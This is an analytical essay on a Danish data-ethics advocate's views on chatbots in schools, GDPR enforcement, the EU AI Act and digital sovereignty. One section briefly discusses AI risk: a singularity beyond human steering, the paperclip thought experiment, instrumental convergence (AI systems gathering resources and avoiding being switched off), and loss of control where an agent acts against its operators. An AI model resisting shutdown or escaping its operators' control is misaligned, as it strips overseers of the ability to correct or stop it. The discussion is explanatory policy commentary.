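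The question about parameters doesn't suit a chatbot well because the word has two meanings. For the bank, a parameter is a factor such as a missed payment. In a language model, the parameters are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and a list of them would not tell Noor why the chatbot criticised her second paragraph. She could ask it for a reason, but it would generate an answer that may not match how it produced the criticism. The school would learn more by asking what text the developer trained the model on, what standing instructions the supplier gives it and how well it does on Danish schoolwork.

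The question about individuals and patterns also misses inferences that a chatbot makes during a conversation. If Noor mentions that she sleeps badly and her parents are separating, the chatbot may infer that she is unhappy and change its tone, even though nobody built it to make predictions about pupils.

The good result on training applies only to the pupils. The developer built the model from text by and about millions of other people, and Tranberg objected in 2023 that most AI companies had taken such material without consent or payment. The think tank's guidance on web scraping requires the informed consent of the people concerned, though it was written about adding scraped data to existing records. Applied to training, that requirement would rule out practically every general-purpose chatbot, including those in Tranberg's own guide. The makers of Apertus, which Tranberg recommends,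 left out websites that had opted out of AI training. That is more than most developers do, but it gives the choice to the website's owner, who may not be the person the text is about.

Personal data is no easier to control after training. Whatever the model has learned about a person is spread across its parameters, so there is no separate file to correct or delete. The developer can block answers about that person, which hides the information without removing it, or retrain the model without the text, which is far too expensive to do for every request.

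People can still control what happens around the model, such as who keeps their chats and for how long. Astrid Haug recommends some alternatives in DataEthics.eu's *Six Charming European Chatbots* (2026). Chat.dk is free for schools and runs in a Danish data centre. The Swiss chatbot Lumo neither logs chats nor trains on them, according to its maker. Switching to one of these would improve the answers about storage and the provider's location, but it would do little for the questions that don't fit.

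Addiction is hard for the school to judge, because the same service that corrects Noor's essay at four o'clock can console her about her parents at eleven. In DataEthics.eu's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us Into Toxic Relationships* (2025), Hinnerk Frech argues that any emotional interaction with a chatbot is toxic by default, since the company behind it wants data and loyal customers. Frech's main example, a caller to a Danish radio programme who was happy with her chatbot boyfriend, is weak support for such a broad claim. Still, the school would lose very little by switching the service off in the evening.

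Whether Noor benefits depends on what she already knows. DataEthics.eu's *The Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, an encyclopaedia article, cites early studies in which these tools saved the most time for people who knew the subject and could check the answers quickly. Pupils usually know too little to do that. According to the article, around a fifth of what such services produce is invented, but the studies behind this figure tested older models on questions about news and elections, so it is weak evidence about homework today. The longer questionnaire mentions the loss of skills only among workers, but a school should worry more about pupils who never acquire them.

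### Jobs, AGI and the singularity

Tranberg's remarks on advanced AI are brief. Her undated slides for the engineers' association IDA include the line "No to singularity & non-human-friendly companies". The singularity is a predicted point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer follow or steer them. The line follows several slides against transhumanism, the project of enhancing people through technology, in which she calls implanted chips useless and insecure. The slides contain slogans without arguments. She seems to reject the singularity as a goal, and she doesn't discuss how likely it is.

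She also tells companies that "It is ethical to employ humans", though none of the five principles mentions employment. This seems to follow from putting people first, but it doesn't settle which people come first. If software reads scans better than radiologists do, a hospital that keeps the radiologists in charge protects their jobs but gives patients less accurate readings.

In her 2023 article, Tranberg listed eight risks of generative AI. The last was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, but she did not explain the danger. She supported the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. She thought the pause should perhaps last until proper regulation was in place, because she did not trust the technology giants to behave responsibly.

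That October, the think tank DataEthics.eu went further, arguing in *Big AI Tech Wants To Disrupt Humanity* (2023) that it should be illegal for companies to work towards AGI without supervision. A month later, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. DataEthics.eu's *OpenAI's Original Board of Directors Tried to do Humanity a Favor* (2023), which a colleague credits to Tranberg, presents those five days as the pause that the experts had asked for. That reading is a stretch, because the board announced no halt to training and said it dismissed Altman because he had not been candid with it.

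Tranberg does not appear to have taken a position on whether AI could cause human extinction, though two of her colleagues have discussed it. In DataEthics.eu's *Only Humans Can Write The Right AI-Legislation* (2023), Mie Oehlenschlager quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "everyone will die", then turns to companies' efforts to shape the law in their favour.

In DataEthics.eu's *The Quest for AGI Continues Despite Dire Warnings From Experts* (2023), Thomas Telving discusses, among other topics, the fear that whoever controls a superintelligence could control the world. He retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. Telving doubts that this is an urgent concern, but he sees the same fault in Instagram's algorithms, which pushed self-harm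 content at girls because it kept them on the platform. He calls the problem "instrumental convergence", but that term normally refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

Some critics of surveillance capitalism reject talk of extinction altogether. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treats it as mainly a distraction from the power of the companies that own the data and the computers. Tranberg shares much of the criticism of surveillance capitalism, but her support for a pause suggests she doesn't draw the same conclusion about extinction. Her position is probably closer to that of the German organisation AlgorithmWatch. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object that AGI gets too much attention while existing models already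 need governing.

The framework offers little on loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't correct or stop it. Most of its questions concern personal data, but an AI agent could break into a power company's network without using any. In its FAQ, DataEthics.eu calls for "human control" of AI. It also quotes principles by Lars Kai Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark, under which a safe system has passed tests, withstands expert attacks and can refuse to act when uncertain. The questionnaire has no questions on any of these. The think tank also didn't copy the question in the EU expert group's assessment list about whether a system has a stop button or another way to abort safely.

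## What Tranberg wants from European law

Tranberg treats the law as a minimum that slowly catches up with ethics. In DataEthics' *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she wrote that telling viewers a computer-generated presenter isn't human was then an ethical rule. The AI Act, the EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, would make it a legal one. Hasselbalch and Tranberg wrote in 2016 that companies can "legally" use data in far more ways than is good for the individual, and they give this as a reason for individuals to take some responsibility too.

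In the same book they called the GDPR "rather well thought out", although many interests had shaped it. They saw a good chance that it would make competition in Europe fairer if regulators enforced it equally against European and foreign companies, and if competition and consumer law backed it up.

### Enforcing the GDPR

Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads any case that crosses borders. For Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, that country is Ireland.

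The effect on speed shows in complaints that the Austrian privacy group noyb filed on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. It accused Google, Facebook and Instagram of making users accept data collection or lose the service. The French regulator fined Google within eight months. It could take the case because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about Google's data processing. The Irish regulator took more than four years over Facebook and Instagram. It had proposed to fine Facebook at most €36 million and to accept the company's main legal argument, but the other European regulators overruled it.

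| Company, regulator and date | Fine | Reason | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (France, January 2019) | €50 million | Unclear information and invalid consent for personalised adverts | 8 months from the complaint |
| Instagram (Ireland, September 2022) | €405 million | Exposing children's contact details | 2 years from the start of the inquiry |
| Facebook and Instagram (Ireland, January 2023) | €390 million | No valid legal basis for personalised adverts | 4 years and 7 months from the complaint |
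| Facebook (Ireland, May 2023) | €1.2 billion | Sending Europeans' data to the United States | Almost 10 years from the first complaint |
| TikTok (Ireland, May 2025) | €530 million | Sending Europeans' data to China | 3 years and 8 months from the start of the inquiry |

Regulators do fine foreign companies, but they impose the fines late and collect them even later. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* put the unpaid GDPR fines owed to the Irish regulator at over €4 billion in autumn 2025. Irish law lets the regulator collect a fine only after a court has confirmed it, and the companies appeal. Even the record fine, €1.2 billion against Meta, was less than four days of the company's advertising revenue that year. The accompanying order to stop sending data to the United States might have hurt Meta more, but a new EU–US agreement made such transfers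 legal again within two months. From April 2027, regulators will normally have 15 months to reach a draft decision in cross-border cases.

Competition law has done some of what Hasselbalch and Tranberg hoped. In 2019 the German competition authority barred Facebook from combining data from its own services and other websites without real consent. In 2023 the EU's highest court confirmed that competition authorities may take breaches of the GDPR into account. The German case ran from 2016 to 2024. The European Commission moved faster under the Digital Markets Act, a newer law for the largest platforms. In April 2025, 13 months after opening a case, it fined Meta €200 million for making users either accept tracking or pay.

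It is less clear that competition became fairer. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, so concentration in that market rose by 17 percent, mostly benefiting Google and Facebook. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018 but lasted among advertising suppliers. The finding supports Hasselbalch and Tranberg's condition if websites kept Google because nobody was enforcing the rules against it, but better enforcement would not help if they kept it because only large companies could afford to comply.

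### The Danish expert group on big tech

The Danish government set up an expert group in June 2022, initially for two years, to propose ways to strengthen democratic control over the largest technology companies. Tranberg was one of eleven members when the group published its first report, *Democratic Control over Big Tech Business Models* (2023). The others included researchers, media executives and specialists in children's digital lives. The recommendations are the group's, and there is no record of who argued for what.

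Several of the 13 recommendations would end tracking by default. The group wanted people to be able to use a service while refusing data collection for profiling. It wanted autoplay, notifications and algorithmic feeds to be off by default, and a button that resets a feed to chronological order. For children, it proposed effective age checks and raising the age at which they can consent to data processing from 13 to 16. It also wanted the Commission to enforce the GDPR against big tech, so that Danish cases no longer had to wait for Ireland. The group admitted that research on social media and well-being is inconclusive, but argued for protecting users until more is known.

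The scope of one recommendation is unclear. The group calls for a blanket ban on the automatic processing of personal data on big tech services, which would end personalised feeds as well as personalised adverts. But it then explains this as extending an EU ban on profile-based advertising to children so that it also covers adults. That ban would be much narrower, though it would still do serious damage to the surveillance business model.

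*Besvarelse af spørgsmål 114 alm. del* (Erhvervsministeriet, 2023), the business ministry's reply to parliament, marks all 13 recommendations as "pursued". The government promised Danish bills on only two of them, the age of consent and age checks. For most of the others, including the ban on profiling, it would look for allies in the EU or submit the idea to a Commission consultation. Parliament then raised the age of consent to 15; the group had asked for 16.

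In its first report, the group addressed AI by asking companies to assess the impact of their algorithms before launch and to check their data for bias. In February 2024, it made 13 more recommendations on how big tech develops and uses AI. According to Erhvervsministeriet's *Ekspertgruppens AI-anbefalinger* (2024), these were meant to give AI a place in society that lets people benefit from its potential.

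### Tranberg on the AI Act

Tranberg published her article on the AI Act first in Danish, in the magazine KommunikationsForum, and then in English eleven days after EU negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. She welcomed binding rules for a technology that she said companies were developing purely for profit. She criticised President Macron, who cited the French company Mistral in arguing for voluntary rules for the large models behind chatbots. To her, this showed that countries lose interest in regulating an industry once they have a promising company in it.

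She was writing before the final text existed, and in several places the law turned out narrower than she expected.

| Tranberg in December 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| It bans systems that manipulate people and get around their free will | The ban covers manipulative techniques that seriously distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| Snapchat could not have launched its chatbot without proving that there was no risk of manipulation | A general chatbot needs no such proof before launch, but must tell users that it is a machine |
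| All AI-generated content needs a label | Developers must mark it in machine-readable form; visible labels are for deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest |
| Police may not predict whether someone will become a criminal | The ban covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Developers "unfortunately" decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk | Developers can exempt some systems on the list of high-risk uses, but never one that profiles people |

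The difference over Snapchat matters most, because Tranberg used a chatbot that children confide in as her example of what the law would prevent. Her worry about developers classifying their own systems was reasonable, but the final text partly addresses it, since a program that ranks job applicants by profiling them stays high-risk whatever its developer thinks.

Tranberg also wondered whether exceptions in the Act would allow the face recognition at Brøndby Stadium in Denmark, which compares spectators with a list of banned hooligans. The Act's ban on live face recognition in public places applies only to law enforcement, so a football club doesn't need an exception from it. The club relies on permission from the Danish data protection authority, which approved the system partly because it immediately deletes the images of anyone not on the list.

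### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR and the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Digital for Planet's *GDPR and AI Act Under Pressure* traces the package to a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, on Europe's weak competitiveness. The Commission wants to cut companies' compliance burden by at least 25 percent by 2029, and by 35 percent for small and medium-sized firms.

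The AI half of the Digital Omnibus has become law. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to delay the full rules for systems that analyse CVs, evaluate exams or assess loan applications, moving the start date from August 2026 to December 2027. One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that companies needed technical standards to turn the legal requirements into practical procedures. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the final regulation was published on 24 July 2026. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a person refused a loan by a bank's AI system has to rely mostly on the GDPR.

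The final regulation also adds some protection. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists new bans, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Commission's AI Office gets a larger role in enforcement, which is the direction the Danish expert group wanted in 2023. Companies can also use personal data more freely to detect bias in their systems.

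The July regulation left out the changes to the GDPR, which are in a separate proposal. According to Clifford Chance (2025), that proposal aims, among other things, to make it easier to use personal data for AI training. A company could rely on its "legitimate interest", which means it would not have to ask people first if its reasons outweigh theirs. People who disagree would have to object. This is less of a change than it sounds, because European regulators had already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest can sometimes justify training, and a German court let Meta train on public posts on that basis in May 2025.

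Under the proposed definition of personal data, information would count as personal only for an organisation that has reasonable means of identifying the person. An advertising firm that knows a browser only by a cookie number could then argue that its record of visits to an Alzheimer's website falls outside the GDPR. *Beyond Simplification* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that the package would weaken core safeguards and make enforcement harder. The EU's data protection authorities broadly supported harmonising the rules and reducing the compliance burden but urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, according to Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes to European digital regulation* (2026).

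Tranberg does not seem to have commented publicly on either half of the proposal. Her objection to AI companies training on people's material without consent dates from 2023, two years before the proposal.

### Digital sovereignty

Regulators find it hard to ban a product that the public sector can't do without. In July 2022 the Danish data protection authority banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's laptops and software in its schools, because the municipality had not properly assessed the risks to pupils. In September the authority suspended the ban to give the municipality time to comply. The schools would not have needed this extra time if they'd had other software ready.

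Dependence also gives foreign governments leverage. The legal publisher Chambers says trade relations with the United States, whose government is willing to use tariffs, are a major reason the EU is reviewing its technology rules. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The path to digital autonomy* treats the dependence as a danger to democracy, because European administrations run on services from companies close to the Trump administration.

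The Danish expert group took up the problem in its last report, in December 2024. DataEthics published an account by one of the group's members, *The Concrete Advice We Gave The Government on Big Tech*. It has no byline, but Tranberg was the only member listed for the think tank. The group advised the government to pay for trials replacing big tech's products in three municipalities and in schools in three municipalities. It also wanted public bodies to stop relying on large social media to reach citizens, and consumers to learn why European shopping platforms protect them better.

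Tranberg is blunter in her own comments, which she keeps separate. She doubts that the municipalities' association would start such trials unless it is ordered and funded to do so. She had also wanted state-supported media, including the broadcaster DR, to build a platform for public debate free of big tech's algorithms, and found the group's final wording "a bit vague". The report suggests considering the Data for Good Foundation as a model for sharing data safely. Tranberg is an unpaid member of the foundation's advisory board, according to her PublicSpaces speaker biography.

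Other governments have found switching slow. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, one of 15 cases that the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen collected as inspiration, is replacing Microsoft's products with open-source software. It phased out Microsoft's email server in late 2025 but, according to Techzine, still depends on Windows and SharePoint. A European supplier may also not stay European. The Dutch firm Solvinity runs the Netherlands' digital identity system, and its sale to the American company Kyndryl caused uproar in parliament.

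### The opposing case and Tranberg's reply

Small firms have the best-founded complaint. Tranberg quotes Nikolaj Wædegaard of the Danish Chamber of Commerce, who supports risk-based rules but says the AI Act's documentation requirements will hit small and medium-sized companies hardest and distort competition. If the paperwork for a high-risk system cost €200,000, it would equal 10 percent of annual revenue for a start-up earning €2 million and 0.01 percent for a company earning €2 billion.

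The number of laws adds to the cost. In a study for the European Parliament, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) find that each law is well targeted on its own but that the combination is very complex. The Centre for European Reform warns that different authorities may apply the AI Act inconsistently, and it wants the EU to make its existing rules work before adding more.

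Europe is also behind in technology. F&P's *Digital simplificering og suverænitet*, from the Danish insurance and pension industry, observes that all the big technology companies are outside Europe. Critics of the AI Act fear that more rules will widen the gap, and that a policy of buying European will leave schools and hospitals with worse tools at a higher price. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen found real European alternatives for several kinds of software, but it concluded that full sovereignty is unrealistic and that switching takes investment. In a Danish Chamber of Commerce survey cited by Teknologisk Institut, 88 percent of respondents used at least one cloud provider from outside the EU and 52 percent wanted to depend on them less, but half did not know whether European services could compete. The Good Lobby (2026) is more optimistic about the quality of the alternatives and thinks the main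 obstacle is getting people to adopt them.

The strong claim that regulation drives innovation comes from another Danish writer, Cancan Wang, who argues in *The New EU AI Act* that common standards will open a larger market for responsible AI. The postponement weakens that argument for now, since companies had to wait for the standards.

Tranberg claims that politicians could turn compliance into an advantage if they wanted to. They would do this by requiring every public body in the EU to buy only legally and ethically responsible technology, and to look in Europe first. This fixes a weakness in the 2016 forecast that ethical companies would win customers. Shoppers rarely pay extra for privacy, but a ministry can require it in a contract and pay for it. A start-up would still have to pay for compliance before winning its first contract, so it would probably need help with that cost.

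Buying European can also conflict with buying ethically. Tranberg named Mistral as a company that would benefit, though it had just led the resistance to binding rules for large models. She feared that its American investors might make it move its legal headquarters to the United States.
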